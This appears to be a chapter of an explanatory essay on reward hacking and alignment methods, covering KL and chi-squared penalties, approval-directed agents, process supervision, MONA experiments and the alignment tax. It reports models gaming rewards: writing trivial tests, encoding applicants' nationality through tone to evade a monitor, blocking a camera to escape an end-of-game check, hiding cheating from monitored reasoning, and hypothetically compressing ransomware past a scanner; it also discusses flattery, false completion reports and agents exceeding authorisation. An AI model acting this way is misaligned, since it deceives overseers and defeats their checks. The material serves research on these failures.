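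Keeping a learner close to an imitator of humans does not guarantee that it stays close to humans. Suppose human assistants never empty the company's bank account, but the imitator gives that action a probability of one in a thousand because its training barely penalizes the mistake. A learner that matches the imitator exactly has a KL divergence of zero from the imitator but an infinite one from the humans.

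Cohen and colleagues argue that the gap is widest in unfamiliar situations. Their theorem concerns an idealized imitator that considers every computer program that could explain the human records and gives shorter programs more weight. Each program that predicts human behavior well has a slightly longer variant. The variant makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened before, such as the first takeover offer for the founder's company, and from then on predicts whatever maximizes the proxy reward. Both programs fit the records equally well. If the extra instructions take 20 bits, the longer program has about a millionth of the shorter one's weight.

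If a learner waits for the event and then maximizes its reward, the one-in-a-million probability adds at most 20 bits to its KL divergence from the imitator, or about 14 in the natural-logarithm units used here. This happens only once, because the imitator then assigns a high probability to the behavior continuing, so continuing it adds almost nothing. The divergence does not grow with the length of the learner's life or depend on how trustworthy the humans were. More records help only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that their number falls extraordinarily slowly.

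A quantilizer would do better, since with $q = 0.01$ it could raise the probability of a one-in-a-million switch to at most one in 10,000 at each opportunity. But its bound is now a multiple of the imitator's disaster rate, and nobody knows how much probability a real network assigns to such behavior.

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an open language model. They trained it to write a teacher's side of a conversation while the original model wrote the student's, and the reward was how positive the student's replies were, as scored by a separate model. They capped the learner's total KL divergence at 10 or 20 for the whole conversation, because they had found that a fixed penalty on divergence either stopped the learner from improving at all or no longer restrained it once it discovered a high-reward strategy.

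The learner, acting as the teacher, learned to write nothing. The student then tended to write nothing back, and an empty reply earned a neutral reward of 0.5 out of 1. Shorter turns also allowed more rewards per conversation. The learner used most of its permitted divergence from the original model on the first few empty turns, after which the original model readily continued the pattern. In longer conversations with the same total limit on divergence, empty turns were at least as frequent, although the average divergence per word was lower. A developer who monitors only that average could miss the change.

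With a KL budget of 10, the learner can always do something that the original model does in only about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues think real teachers repeatedly fall silent in far fewer conversations than that, so the learner had moved further from human behavior than from the original model's imitation of it. GPT-3.5 compared pairs of conversations and preferred the original model's to the learner's in 85 percent of cases when the budget was 10, and in 89 percent when it was 20.

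The experiment is good evidence that a learner can turn an imitator toward simple, unhuman behavior while keeping the KL divergence between them small. It is much weaker evidence of danger, because the learner became rude rather than destructive, and the experiment did not show that the most rewarding policies are generally simple, which the theorem requires. The theorem also assumes an ideal imitator that is far from any real network, though Cohen and colleagues expect more careful and open-minded systems to come closer to it.

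Cohen and his coauthors propose replacing the imitator with a more pessimistic one, which he had developed earlier with Hutter and Neel Nanda. It keeps every explanation of the human records that is still plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. For example, if three explanations remain for how human assistants treat a supplier who hasn't replied, each action gets the lowest of its three probabilities.

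| Action | Explanation A | Explanation B | Explanation C | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | 50% | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| Wait a day | 50% | 40% | 59.9% | 40% |
| Empty the company's account | 0 | 0 | 0.1% | 0 |

The remaining 20 percent of the time, the imitator asks a person what to do. If one of the surviving explanations is correct, the imitator never gives an action more probability than people do, so a learner is at least as close to people as it is to the imitator. The requests provably become rare over time.

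Nobody yet knows a practical way to build this imitator. Training several networks and using the lowest probability that any of them assigns might approximate it, but the networks could all make the same mistake, and Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend the approach where a catastrophe is possible. They add that any penalty of this kind may limit a superhuman system's performance, and they aim for performance that is "decently-superhuman" and not catastrophic.

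### Penalties based on where the learner ends up

Other researchers keep the ordinary imitator and change how they measure departure from it. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, begin with a definition of a reasonable proxy. Under the original policy, its scores must have a positive correlation $r$ with the true reward. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy gives a policy with a lower true reward than the original. If $G$ is the learner's gain over the original policy, in standard deviations of each reward, they prove that

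$$G_{\text{true}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(G_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

The *chi-squared divergence*, $\chi^2$, is the average of $\mu(s,a)/\mu_0(s,a) - 1$ over the situations the learner encounters and the actions it takes in them. Here $\mu(s,a)$ is how often the learner is in situation $s$ and takes action $a$, and $\mu_0(s,a)$ is how often the original policy does.

For a quantilizer making a single decision, $\chi^2$ equals $1/q - 1$, so the theorem's guarantee is easy to calculate. With normal scores and $r = 0.8$, choosing from the top half guarantees a true gain of 0.25 standard deviations, but choosing from the top tenth guarantees no gain. With $r = 0.95$, choosing from the top tenth guarantees 0.86 standard deviations, and choosing from the top hundredth guarantees no gain. The true gain may be much larger than the guarantee, but a proxy's looking excellent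 on ordinary human work is not enough by itself to justify much optimization.

The formula differs from the usual KL penalty in two ways. It uses chi-squared divergence, which grows much faster than KL divergence when the learner does something the original policy almost never does, so it discourages using up the whole permitted departure on one rare action. The penalty also depends on which situations the learner gets into, not only on what it does in each. In a simulator of diabetes treatment, a learner that gave slightly less insulin than the original policy at each step stayed close to it by the usual measure, while the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. An assistant that adds one small task to the founder's workload each day could exhaust her in the same way.

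Laidlaw and colleagues compared these penalties in the diabetes simulator and four other settings. In the diabetes simulator, the original policy scored −72.6 (in thousands), and training on the proxy without a penalty lowered the score to −599. The usual KL penalty gave −73.4, which prevented the large drop but did not improve on the original policy. Laidlaw and colleagues' own penalty gave −47.6, close to the −43.4 from training on the true reward. In a simulated pandemic, the best penalty reached only −10.2, compared with −12.3 for the original policy and −2.7 for training on the true reward, so it achieved less than a quarter of the possible improvement.

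When a chatbot gives a single reply, the learner's behavior doesn't affect which situations it faces, so only the change from KL to chi-squared matters. In that setting, the new penalty scored 16.94 and the usual one 16.81, a difference smaller than the variation between runs of the usual method. The larger gains should appear for agents that act over many steps, such as personal assistants.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same definition and treats the problem as robust optimization, which looks for choices that do well even in the worst case. Both approaches need an estimate of $r$, which requires an independent measure of the true reward on ordinary human work. The founder could supply a rough measure by carefully reviewing a few hundred past decisions, as long as her judgments are sound. Choosing the strength of the penalty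 is harder. Laidlaw and colleagues tried many strengths in a simulator and reported the one with the highest true reward, but the founder couldn't run that comparison in a real launch.

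## Rewarding steps a person approves instead of results

A limit on how far a learner may move from human behavior restricts good unusual steps as much as bad ones. The founder can often tell them apart in advance, even if she would never have thought of the step herself. A developer can use that judgment by rewarding each step for how promising the founder finds it beforehand, regardless of how it turns out. The assistant can then carry out long plans, but training gives it no reason to adopt a plan whose purpose she cannot see.

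### Approval-directed agents

In 2014, Christiano proposed an agent that estimates how highly its overseer would rate each possible action if she considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. In chess, it would play the moves she thinks are good, which are not always the moves that win. An action has to look good to both the agent and the overseer, so the less able of the two limits how good the agent's decisions can be.

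In return, Christiano expected such an agent to fail gently. If the founder is exhausted and approves proposals after a glance, the assistant's work becomes careless, and she soon notices. An assistant with a slightly wrong goal could pursue that goal with all its skill, and would have a reason to keep her from finding out.

The overseer's ratings have to reflect how bad each mistake would be. In Christiano's example, an agent deciding whether to drive across a bridge thinks it has a 1 percent chance of collapsing, and believes that the overseer knows whether it will. If she gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour 0.01, so the agent crosses. If she rates driving into the river at −1,000 and an unnecessary detour at 0.9, crossing has an expected rating of about −9, so the agent takes the detour.

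An agent that depends on ratings might try to influence the person who gives them. Suppose that flattering the founder raises every rating she gives that day by 0.2, and that she would normally rate an honest report at 0.7 and flattery at 0.6. An agent that maximizes the rating it receives will flatter her, because flattery earns 0.8 and honesty earns only 0.7. Christiano's agent compares the ratings she would give both actions in the same mood, so it reports honestly. To learn this comparison, it needs her to rate some actions that it did not take. Christiano admitted that the agent could still seize control of the ratings if it came to expect that it would do so and reward itself for it, because that expectation could fulfill itself.

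The agent may also find an action that the overseer rates highly only because she misunderstands it. Readers of Christiano's essay discussed an extreme case in which the agent searches through long sequences of actions and finds one whose description alone would brainwash the overseer. Searching one step at a time makes this much less likely. An overseer who is smarter than the process that generates the proposals is better protection, and Christiano proposes to provide one through amplification.

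### Training with praise and blame

TAMER is an older, simpler system that works in much the same way, and Cotra cites it as an example of narrow reinforcement learning. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009), a person watches the program work and signals approval or disapproval. TAMER uses these signals to learn a function $\hat H(s,a)$ that predicts the person's feedback on action $a$ in situation $s$, then takes the action with the highest predicted feedback.

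The trainer considers an action's long-term effects before responding to it, so TAMER does not add up future rewards. Knox and Stone point out that this removes most of the credit assignment problem. The rest comes from human reaction times, which TAMER handles by spreading each signal over the last few actions. In two tasks, one of them Tetris, people with no programming skill trained TAMER to perform well in fewer attempts than standard learning programs needed. Knox and Stone expected the trainer's knowledge to limit how well TAMER could perform.

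Adding up future praise can go wrong because people tend to give more praise than blame. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) found that this causes trouble in tasks that end when the program reaches its goal. A program that looks far ahead can earn more by going around in circles than by finishing, a problem the paper calls *positive circuits*. Suppose the founder gives her assistant 0.5 points for each polite email in a negotiation and 5 points for closing the deal. With a discount factor of $\gamma$, endless polite emails are worth $0.5/(1-\gamma)$, which exceeds 5 whenever $\gamma$ is above 0.9 and reaches 50 at 0.99. With $\gamma = 0$, the assistant compares only the immediate rewards of 5 and 0.5, so it closes the deal at the first opportunity.

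These experiments supported having programs consider only immediate reward in tasks that end at a goal. But when Knox and Stone changed simple tasks so that rewards continued after the program reached the goal, programs that looked far ahead also learned successfully. A personal assistant's job contains both kinds of task. The founder may employ the assistant for years, but each negotiation ends, and the assistant could get more reward by prolonging it.

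### When approved steps add up to an outcome

A reader of Cotra's summary raised a similar objection to narrow reinforcement learning. A learner rewarded for reasonable choices might create situations in which some choice is especially reasonable, like a villain who stages a threat to be seen defeating it. The assistant that lets a dispute with the printer grow before settling it does this on a small scale.

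Christiano replied that this depends on the time horizon and on how people calculate the rewards. If they reward the change in a state's rating $V$, as in the earlier comparison of training methods, a staged crisis earns no net reward. When the dispute lowers the launch's rating from 50 points to 20 and the settlement raises it back to 50, the rewards are −30 and +30.

The next objection was that over $T$ steps these rewards telescope to $V(s_T) - V(s_0)$, so a learner that maximizes their sum optimizes the final state, which narrow reinforcement learning was supposed to avoid. Training then favors any method that makes the quarter look good to the founder at the end, including methods she could not understand and methods that only improve appearances.

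Discounting gives a range of intermediate cases:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)\big] = \gamma^{T-1}V(s_T) - V(s_0) + (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\gamma^{t-1}V(s_t).$$

When $\gamma = 1$, only the final state counts. As $\gamma$ approaches 0, only the next state counts, and for values in between, the states along the way matter too. In the earlier example, telling an investor about a delay lost 10 points and then gained 30. The total is now $-10 + 30\gamma$, so the assistant tells the investor only if $\gamma$ is above one third.

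Christiano answered that the horizon should be kept short. He wrote that narrow reinforcement learning is meant to get roughly human-level behavior from human-level oversight, and that optimizing a person's sense of value over a short horizon seemed fine for that. In broad reinforcement learning, people judge actions they cannot understand by consequences they can observe, but in the narrow kind they would not try to judge such actions. This answer resolves the objection by giving up on superhuman behavior at this stage and leaving it to amplification. It leaves open how short the horizon has to be, which depends on how much harm the assistant could arrange within it.

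### Grading the steps or the answer

Some early tests of step-by-step feedback for language models used math problems because people can check both the reasoning and the answer. *Process supervision* rewards each correct step of a solution, while *outcome supervision* rewards a correct final answer.

In 2022, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared process supervision with outcome supervision on grade-school math word problems. Outcome supervision produced about as many correct answers with much less labeling, but more of those answers rested on faulty reasoning. To get correct reasoning, they needed either process supervision or a reward model that imitated it. Their best results lowered the share of wrong answers from the previous record of 16.8 percent to 12.7 percent, and the share of correct answers with faulty reasoning from 14.0 to 3.4 percent.

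A year later, Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI found that process supervision also gave more correct answers on harder, competition-style problems. People labeled about 800,000 steps in solutions written by a language model, and the researchers trained a reward model on these labels. They generated 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems and kept the one the reward model rated most likely to be correct at every step. The chosen solution was right 78.2 percent of the time, compared with 72.4 percent for a reward model trained on final answers and 69.6 percent for a majority vote. The researchers used the reward models only to choose among finished solutions, so the experiment did not show what happens when a model trains against step-by-step scores.

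Developers of reasoning models have since relied heavily on outcomes. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported in January 2025 that it had trained its R1 model largely on whether final answers were right. It listed reward models that grade each step among its unsuccessful attempts. General reasoning is hard to divide into steps, a correct intermediate step is hard to recognize, and DeepSeek found that training against a learned grader of steps led to reward hacking. Two months later, OpenAI researchers reported that penalizing a model for thinking about cheating could teach it to cheat without mentioning it. In mathematics, developers can give up process supervision with little loss because they can still check the final answer. The founder's quarter has no final answer to check, so the case for judging steps is stronger there.

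### How MONA separates approval from outcomes

Grading every step does not by itself prevent the telescoping problem, because ordinary reinforcement learning adds the grades together, so a step also earns credit for making later steps score well. *MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"; Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) removes that credit. It trains each step only on that step's own grade, which the person approving it bases on the consequences she can foresee, however far ahead.

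Where ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the discounted sum of rewards, MONA favors the action $a$ in situation $s_i$ that maximizes

$$r^I(s_i,a) + r^A(s_i,a).$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. She makes that estimate without seeing what the action leads to.

Farquhar and colleagues state the difference as a theorem about *control incentives*. An agent has a control incentive on a quantity if, in a diagram of what affects what, a path runs from its decision through that quantity to something its training maximizes. Ordinary reinforcement learning creates control incentives on every later state and reward, while MONA creates them only on the current state, the immediate reward and the current approval. The founder's assistant would therefore have no incentive to shape how she rates next month's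 report, but it would still have an incentive to make today's proposal look better than it is.

The theorem describes what training rewards, which does not fully determine what the assistant does. The assistant may still take the first step of a harmful plan because that step looks good by itself, or it may keep a habit of deceiving people that it learned in earlier training. Farquhar and colleagues consider the first case much less dangerous than an active search for harmful plans.

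### Three tests against ordinary reinforcement learning

Farquhar and colleagues built three environments in which a harmful strategy takes at least two steps. In each comparison, both methods received the same rewards, but only ordinary reinforcement learning passed credit from later steps back to earlier ones.

In the programming environment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a problem and then code to solve it. A second model checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the whole problem. The first model earned reward when its code passed those tests. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write tests that were easy to pass. When asked for code to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, then wrote code that returned the list unchanged. With MONA, the model earned less reward in training but did better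 on a separate set of thorough tests.

In the second environment, the model summarized a loan application, was supposed to leave out the applicant's nationality, and then accepted or rejected the application based on the summary alone. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70 percent of the time. A correct decision earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$.

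The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored above 0.4, although a monitor found almost no mention of nationality in its summaries. It had learned to convey nationality through tone. One applicant marked for acceptance in the data was a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113. The model described her finances favorably, but when the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", it wrote a warning that she had very little disposable income. Changing applicants' nationalities sharply reduced this model's score but did not affect the MONA model's score of about 0.4.

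The experiment is weaker evidence that monitoring caused the concealment. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and it still conveyed nationality through tone. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training.

The third environment was a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earned a point for each box it pushed into the hole, and the camera was supposed to end the game after the first box. An agent trained to look far enough ahead learned to block the camera with a box and then push both boxes in. With MONA, the agent pushed in one box, as intended. In another run, an agent had already learned to block the camera every time, and training it with MONA removed the behavior.

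In the grid, the researchers varied how many steps ahead the agent was trained to optimize. Longer horizons made hacking more common, but they also helped the agent do the task when the researchers added random errors to the approval. Even with large errors, at least one horizon gave good performance without hacking. When the agent needed more boxes to block the camera, longer horizons were safe. To use this result to choose a horizon for the founder's assistant, a developer would need to know how many steps the assistant's easiest harmful plan would take.

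### Where approval has to come from

Approval must depend on what the overseer expects to happen, not on what happened. Farquhar and colleagues tested a shortcut on the loan task, in which a frozen copy of the model made the decision from each summary and the result served as the approval. Hacking returned, and the model being trained learned to slant its summaries so that the frozen copy would make the decision that matched the applicant's nationality.

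Farquhar and colleagues describe several ways for an overseer to decide whether to approve a step. The most cautious is to approve it only if it would help her finish the task herself. A less strict way is to estimate how useful the step would be if the agent continued, without seeing what it does next. They expect this to be the right choice in many cases, because plans are easier to evaluate than to produce. She could also ask people who forecast better than she does, such as traders in a prediction market. But the traders might notice that a loan summary conveys nationality and correctly predict a high score without explaining why. If she carries out the whole plan before approving its first step, she is back to ordinary reinforcement learning.

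Training on approval can make an AI assistant better than the humans it would otherwise imitate. Suppose that when a supplier goes quiet, human assistants phone half the time and wait a day the other half. If they then continue as usual, phoning leads to on-time delivery in 80 percent of cases and waiting in 50 percent, so an AI that imitates them averages 65 percent. Writing to the supplier's manufacturer would work 85 percent of the time, but no assistant has tried it. If the founder can estimate these chances correctly, MONA trains her AI assistant to write to the manufacturer. Farquhar and colleagues prove more generally that if approval accurately measures how well an expert would do after each action, the resulting policy is at least as good as the expert's in every situation.

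### What MONA cannot prevent or discover

MONA does not discourage harmful strategies that take only one step. It does not stop a chatbot from telling a user what she wants to hear, for example, because a single flattering reply earns its reward immediately. In the programming environment, the model could have cheated in the second step alone by writing code that recognized each test and returned the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise making each step as large as people can accurately evaluate, but no larger. The founder could approve an email or a day's schedule in one step, but probably not a month of negotiations.

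An agent trained with MONA also does not learn a good strategy if the overseer fails to foresee its value. Farquhar and colleagues say that AlphaGo's Move 37 would have been difficult or impossible to learn this way. They describe a Pareto frontier between an agent's capacity for "novel excellence" and the strength of the evidence that its actions will do good, where improving one means giving up some of the other. This is Cotra's tradeoff in a form that a developer can adjust by changing the horizon or the source of approval. The MONA experiments measure only part of the tradeoff, because each environment was built around a bad strategy that the overseer failed to anticipate, and none included a good strategy that the overseer would also have missed.

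In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA to train the AI systems of the time, because they thought those systems could do only limited harm and developers could probably detect and correct reward hacking. They recommended better monitoring first, except where even rare, well-hidden failures would be unacceptable. They also warned against using a monitor's verdicts as a reward in ordinary reinforcement learning. Suppose an agent has to make money and discovers that it can send ransomware. If training penalizes the agent whenever a scanner catches the ransomware, the agent may learn to compress the malicious code so that the scanner misses it. With MONA, compressing the code earns no extra reward unless it makes the step look better to the overseer.

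### Replacing perfect approval with a learned model

The main camera experiments calculated approval from a policy already known to be correct, which nobody has for a personal assistant. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, March 2026) replaced this calculation with two learned classifiers. One estimated the probability that an action was part of intended behavior, the other estimated the probability that it was part of a hack, and the approval was the difference between them.

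| Training | Reward hacking | Intended behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data released by the original researchers, and Heath did not repeat those training runs. With learned approval, the agent never hacked, but it also rarely did the intended task. Heath attributes this mainly to too little training. The run in the last row lasted 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and most of the new results come from a single run per setting. An agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack, so the zero in the last row is weak evidence of safety. With longer training, the agent might learn the intended behavior or start hacking.

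The classifiers also had to learn to predict hacks from examples that someone had already identified. MONA is meant to avoid this requirement, since its main attraction is that the overseer can prevent a hack without recognizing it. The founder could label only the past cases in which she discovered that an assistant had misled her.

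## How large the cost of alignment is, and whether there always is one

An agent trained with MONA is easier to trust, but it misses good strategies that its overseer fails to foresee. Researchers call such losses an *alignment tax*, meaning what developers give up to have an aligned system instead of the best unaligned one. The idea goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, and Christiano popularized the term, including in a 2019 talk on the state of alignment research. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* explains that the tax can take the form of extra development time, extra computing or lower performance, as well as money. At one extreme the tax is zero, and nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system. At the other extreme, aligning a system makes it useless, so people have to choose between an unaligned system and none.

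Christiano distinguishes between getting developers to accept the alignment tax and reducing it. According to the EA Forum, the first could mean persuading developers individually or helping them coordinate. The second means either advancing the kinds of AI that are easiest to align or finding ways to align the kinds that already work best. Amplification is an attempt to reduce the tax.

### What the tax consists of

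The founder would notice the tax if the safer of two assistants wrote worse emails, cost more or came out after her launch. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, named these costs in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A *performance tax* is a drop in ability compared with an unaligned version. A *development tax* is what the developer spends on alignment, such as researchers' time, computing and pay for human raters. A *time-to-deployment tax* is the calendar time it takes to align a pretrained model enough to release it.

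Leike's figures for the last two come from InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained on human demonstrations and preferences. He guessed that the work cost 5 to 20 percent as much as developing GPT-3, and most of that would have been the same for a model ten times larger or smaller. Computing was a small part of the cost. According to the 2022 paper by Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, the reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT used less than 2 percent as much computing as GPT-3's original training. The process took about nine months for GPT-3, and by the time Leike wrote, OpenAI could do it in three by reusing data and code. He warned against projecting this trend forward, because the old process no longer aligns models once they do work that people struggle to evaluate.

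Leike also suggested a way to express a performance tax in money, by asking how much extra computing the aligned model needs to recover the lost quality. If it has to write $n$ drafts instead of one for a fraction $p$ of its tasks, the extra computing is

$$p\,(n-1).$$

Writing two drafts for every task is a tax of 100 percent, and writing four drafts for a tenth of tasks is a tax of 30 percent. (Leike gives 40 percent for the four-draft case because he counts all four drafts, though in the two-draft case he counts only the extra one.) The conversion assumes that someone can tell which draft is best.

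The alignment tax people will tolerate depends on what the model is for. Leike thought that even 10 percent might be prohibitive for a commercial language model, because customers can easily switch to a competitor. An AI system that does alignment research has no competitor to undercut it. If its work would cost 1 percent of a new model's development budget without a tax, a 1,000 percent tax would raise that to only 11 percent. This reasoning no longer holds if the tax accumulates across generations of models. An extra 10 percent per generation, for example, would compound to 61 percent after five.

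*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) distinguishes two kinds of competitiveness. A proposal has *training competitiveness* if a team with a reasonable lead could use it without losing that lead, so development costs and delays count against it. It has *performance competitiveness* if the finished system can do the jobs people want advanced AI to do. Hubinger requires both, along with alignment, because doing nothing is quite safe but doesn't help anyone.

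An alignment method can be competitive in some respects but not others. AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* considers training the most advanced AI systems to have human values. It rates this approach as very competitive on performance and fairly competitive on cost, but not very competitive on timing, because human values are probably harder to get right than the targets of other proposals. If that is correct, the founder might prefer an assistant built this way to any other, but have to run her launch before it is ready.

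### Lower test scores and undiscovered strategies

People use "alignment tax" to make two different claims. One is that alignment training makes a model worse at things it could already do, such as translating French. The other is that people who insist on understanding an AI's plans give up the plans they cannot understand. Cotra's fourth premise depends on the second claim, so a model's translation score is weak evidence for or against that premise.

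Christiano's particle accelerator is an example of a forgone plan. The people in charge must either approve the AI's design without understanding it or reject it. Suppose the AI's design would settle a question in two years, and the best human design would take twenty. If the physicists reject the AI's design, nobody builds it and nobody learns that it would have saved eighteen years. A developer who rewards only designs that physicists can follow would never see the proposal, because training would have discouraged the AI from producing it.

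A benchmark cannot reveal this loss. Say that a learner trained without regard for alignment achieves a result of $U$, that the same learner achieves $A$ after alignment training, and that it could have achieved $B$ if somebody had been able to write down the true objective. The full cost of the developer's caution and ignorance is

$$B - A = (B - U) + (U - A).$$

Benchmarks measure only $U - A$. With $U = 60$, $A = 62$ and $B = 90$, they would show that alignment training raised performance by 2 points, but not that the learner fell 28 points short of what it could have done. Both versions learned mainly from human text, and neither discovered the better accelerator, so comparing them does not reveal that it exists.

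In principle, researchers could find $B$ by letting a learner try out plans that nobody understands and recording the results. Go programs can do this because losing a game does no harm, so AlphaGo Zero's victories are among the few measurements of how much human guidance can reduce performance. Accelerators take decades to build, and a founder can launch her product only once, so repeated trials aren't practical in those cases. The experiment would also require carrying out plans nobody has examined, which the caution was meant to prevent.

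Leike's conversion of lost capability into extra computing fails here too. If human assistants would propose a brilliant launch plan once in a thousand attempts, an assistant that imitates them has a 50% chance of producing it within about 700 drafts. But if the founder rejects the plan because she cannot follow it, more drafts will not change that, so no amount of computing makes up for the loss.

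None of this shows that the loss is large. Some plans that nobody understands are simply bad. If a share $g$ of them would bring a gain $G$ and the rest would cause a loss $L$, rejecting all of them costs the founder something on average only if

$$g > \frac{L}{G+L}.$$

If a failed launch would hurt the founder four times as much as a brilliant one would help, more than 80 percent of the incomprehensible plans would have to be good for her to benefit from accepting them. An assistant that has learned to score well on a flawed proxy may fall far short of that. Insisting on comprehensible plans therefore sacrifices a lot only if the assistant is already both very capable and well aligned, which the founder cannot confirm.

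### How alignment training affects test scores

The evidence on whether alignment training damages existing abilities is better, and most of it is reassuring. Ouyang and colleagues found that training GPT-3 on human preferences lowered its scores on four standard tests: SQuAD and DROP, which involve answering questions about a passage of text; HellaSwag, which involves choosing the most plausible continuation of a scene; and a French-to-English translation test.

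Alongside the updates that raised the reward, the researchers continued some of the original training by adding updates that raised the probability the model gave to ordinary text from its pretraining data. This reduced the performance losses on all four tests and lifted the model above GPT-3 on HellaSwag, though it still trailed GPT-3 on the other three. Leike describes the regressions as mostly but not entirely mitigated.

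Also in 2022, Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic gave the same kind of training to models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Afterward, the small models did much worse on tests of knowledge, reading and common sense. The two largest, with 13 and 52 billion parameters, did better than before when they saw only the question, and as well as before when the prompt also contained a few solved examples. Solved examples show a model what kind of answer people want. Since the gain disappeared when the prompt included them, the results suggest that alignment training mainly drew out abilities the models already had. This is a modest version of what Cotra hoped for when she described GPT-3's unused medical knowledge.

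Both results come from old models, and the tests measured general competence with answers a few words long. In 2025, Tiansheng Huang and colleagues found a clearer loss of capability in models trained to reason at length before answering. Training a model to reason had made it more likely to comply with harmful requests. Safety training afterwards reversed this but lowered accuracy on difficult mathematics and science questions, a loss they called a *safety tax*. The size of the loss depended heavily on the safety examples. Short refusals with almost no reasoning nearly eliminated harmful answers but lowered accuracy much more than examples in which the model reasoned about the request first. This looks like damage from a crude method, since a model trained to refuse after one line of reasoning may also learn to reason less about mathematics problems.

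These researchers also use "alignment" to mean something much narrower than trying to do what the user wants. Refusing to explain how to make a weapon restricts the user, and it would reduce performance on some requests even if training had no side effects. Trying to do what the user wants, such as booking a dinner for twenty because the founder prefers it, doesn't restrict anyone.

For the most recent commercial models, the public evidence compares each model with its predecessor. In 2026, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 reported that the model was meaningfully better at cybersecurity but more inclined than GPT-5.5 to go beyond the user's intent in coding tasks. GPT-6 Astra improved in both ability and conduct. OpenAI reports that it scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7 percent at roughly 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol.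 GPT-6 Astra also no longer exceeded its authorized target in the test described earlier.

These are the company's own figures, and successive models differ in far more than their alignment training, so the figures don't measure the size of any alignment tax. They do show that a more capable model need not behave worse. Test scores also would not reflect some of the effort and time OpenAI put into the improvement. Its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra lists stricter isolation, monitoring of everything the model does, including its written reasoning, and an alignment evaluation that a model must pass before employees can use it. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI also paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks and held back certain larger reinforcement learning runs for longer. It restarted the biggest of these on August 28.

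### Whether a useful assistant has to be an aligned one

Some people doubt that there is any tradeoff. They argue that on a fuzzy task, being capable means doing what the user wants. A chess program can play excellent chess without taking its owner's wishes into account, but a personal assistant that ignores its user's wishes is a bad assistant. An assistant that hacks its reward by inventing refunds is also a defective product, and its developer has to fix it or lose customers. Efforts to make assistants more capable should therefore also make them more aligned.

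InstructGPT is good evidence that the alignment tax can be negative. Leike writes that pretrained models are hard to work with because they aren't trying to help, and that most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to base models of similar size. In one comparison, raters preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. For those raters, alignment training improved the model more than making it over a hundred times larger. Tests on SQuAD and French translation alone would not have shown that the tax was strongly negative.

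GPT-6 Astra also fits the argument. Businesses do not want software that breaks into systems outside its assignment, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to correct that behavior. It did so within one generation, according to its own test.

The weakness of the argument is that customers pay for what they can see. Suppose an honest assistant completes 90 of the founder's 100 jobs and tells her that it failed at the other 10. A rival with exactly the same ability reports that it finished all 100. She gives one point for each job she believes was done, and takes away 9 points for each false report she catches. If she catches a share $c$ of them, the rival's expected rating is

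$$90 + 10\,\big[(1-c) - 9c\big] = 100 - 100c.$$

The honest assistant scores 90. The rival scores 50 if the founder catches half of its false reports and 95 if she catches 5 percent. It scores lower than the honest assistant only if she catches more than one false report in ten, even though she cares nine times as much about being deceived as about getting a job done.

For office chores, $c$ is high. A form is either filed or missing, and thousands of customers can compare experiences, so commercial pressure works well: a dishonest product gets a bad reputation even if each customer catches very little. For the question of whether the founder should have launched in March, $c$ is close to zero, and it stays there however many customers compare experiences, because none of them saw what would have happened otherwise. The experiments with rubrics and simulated users showed the same pattern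 on a small scale. Training improved what the judge could detect and worsened what it could not.

Companies have also released models with known faults. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 despite finding that it overstepped users' intentions more than its predecessor did, presumably because customers valued its other capabilities. Leike recalls an older case, in which OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with stricter safety measures than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, and those competitors became more popular. He cautions that the products also differed in other ways.

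A further problem would remain even if customers could judge everything they bought. The best possible assistant may be an aligned one, but the founder still cannot tell it apart from an equally skilled assistant with slightly different aims, because both will do excellent work as long as the difference doesn't show. To protect herself from the misaligned assistant, she has to restrict both, for example by rejecting plans she cannot follow. Restricting the aligned one makes it less useful without making her any safer. Cotra's tradeoff comes from this need for assurance, and it is compatible with the claim that a perfectly aligned assistant would be the most useful of all.

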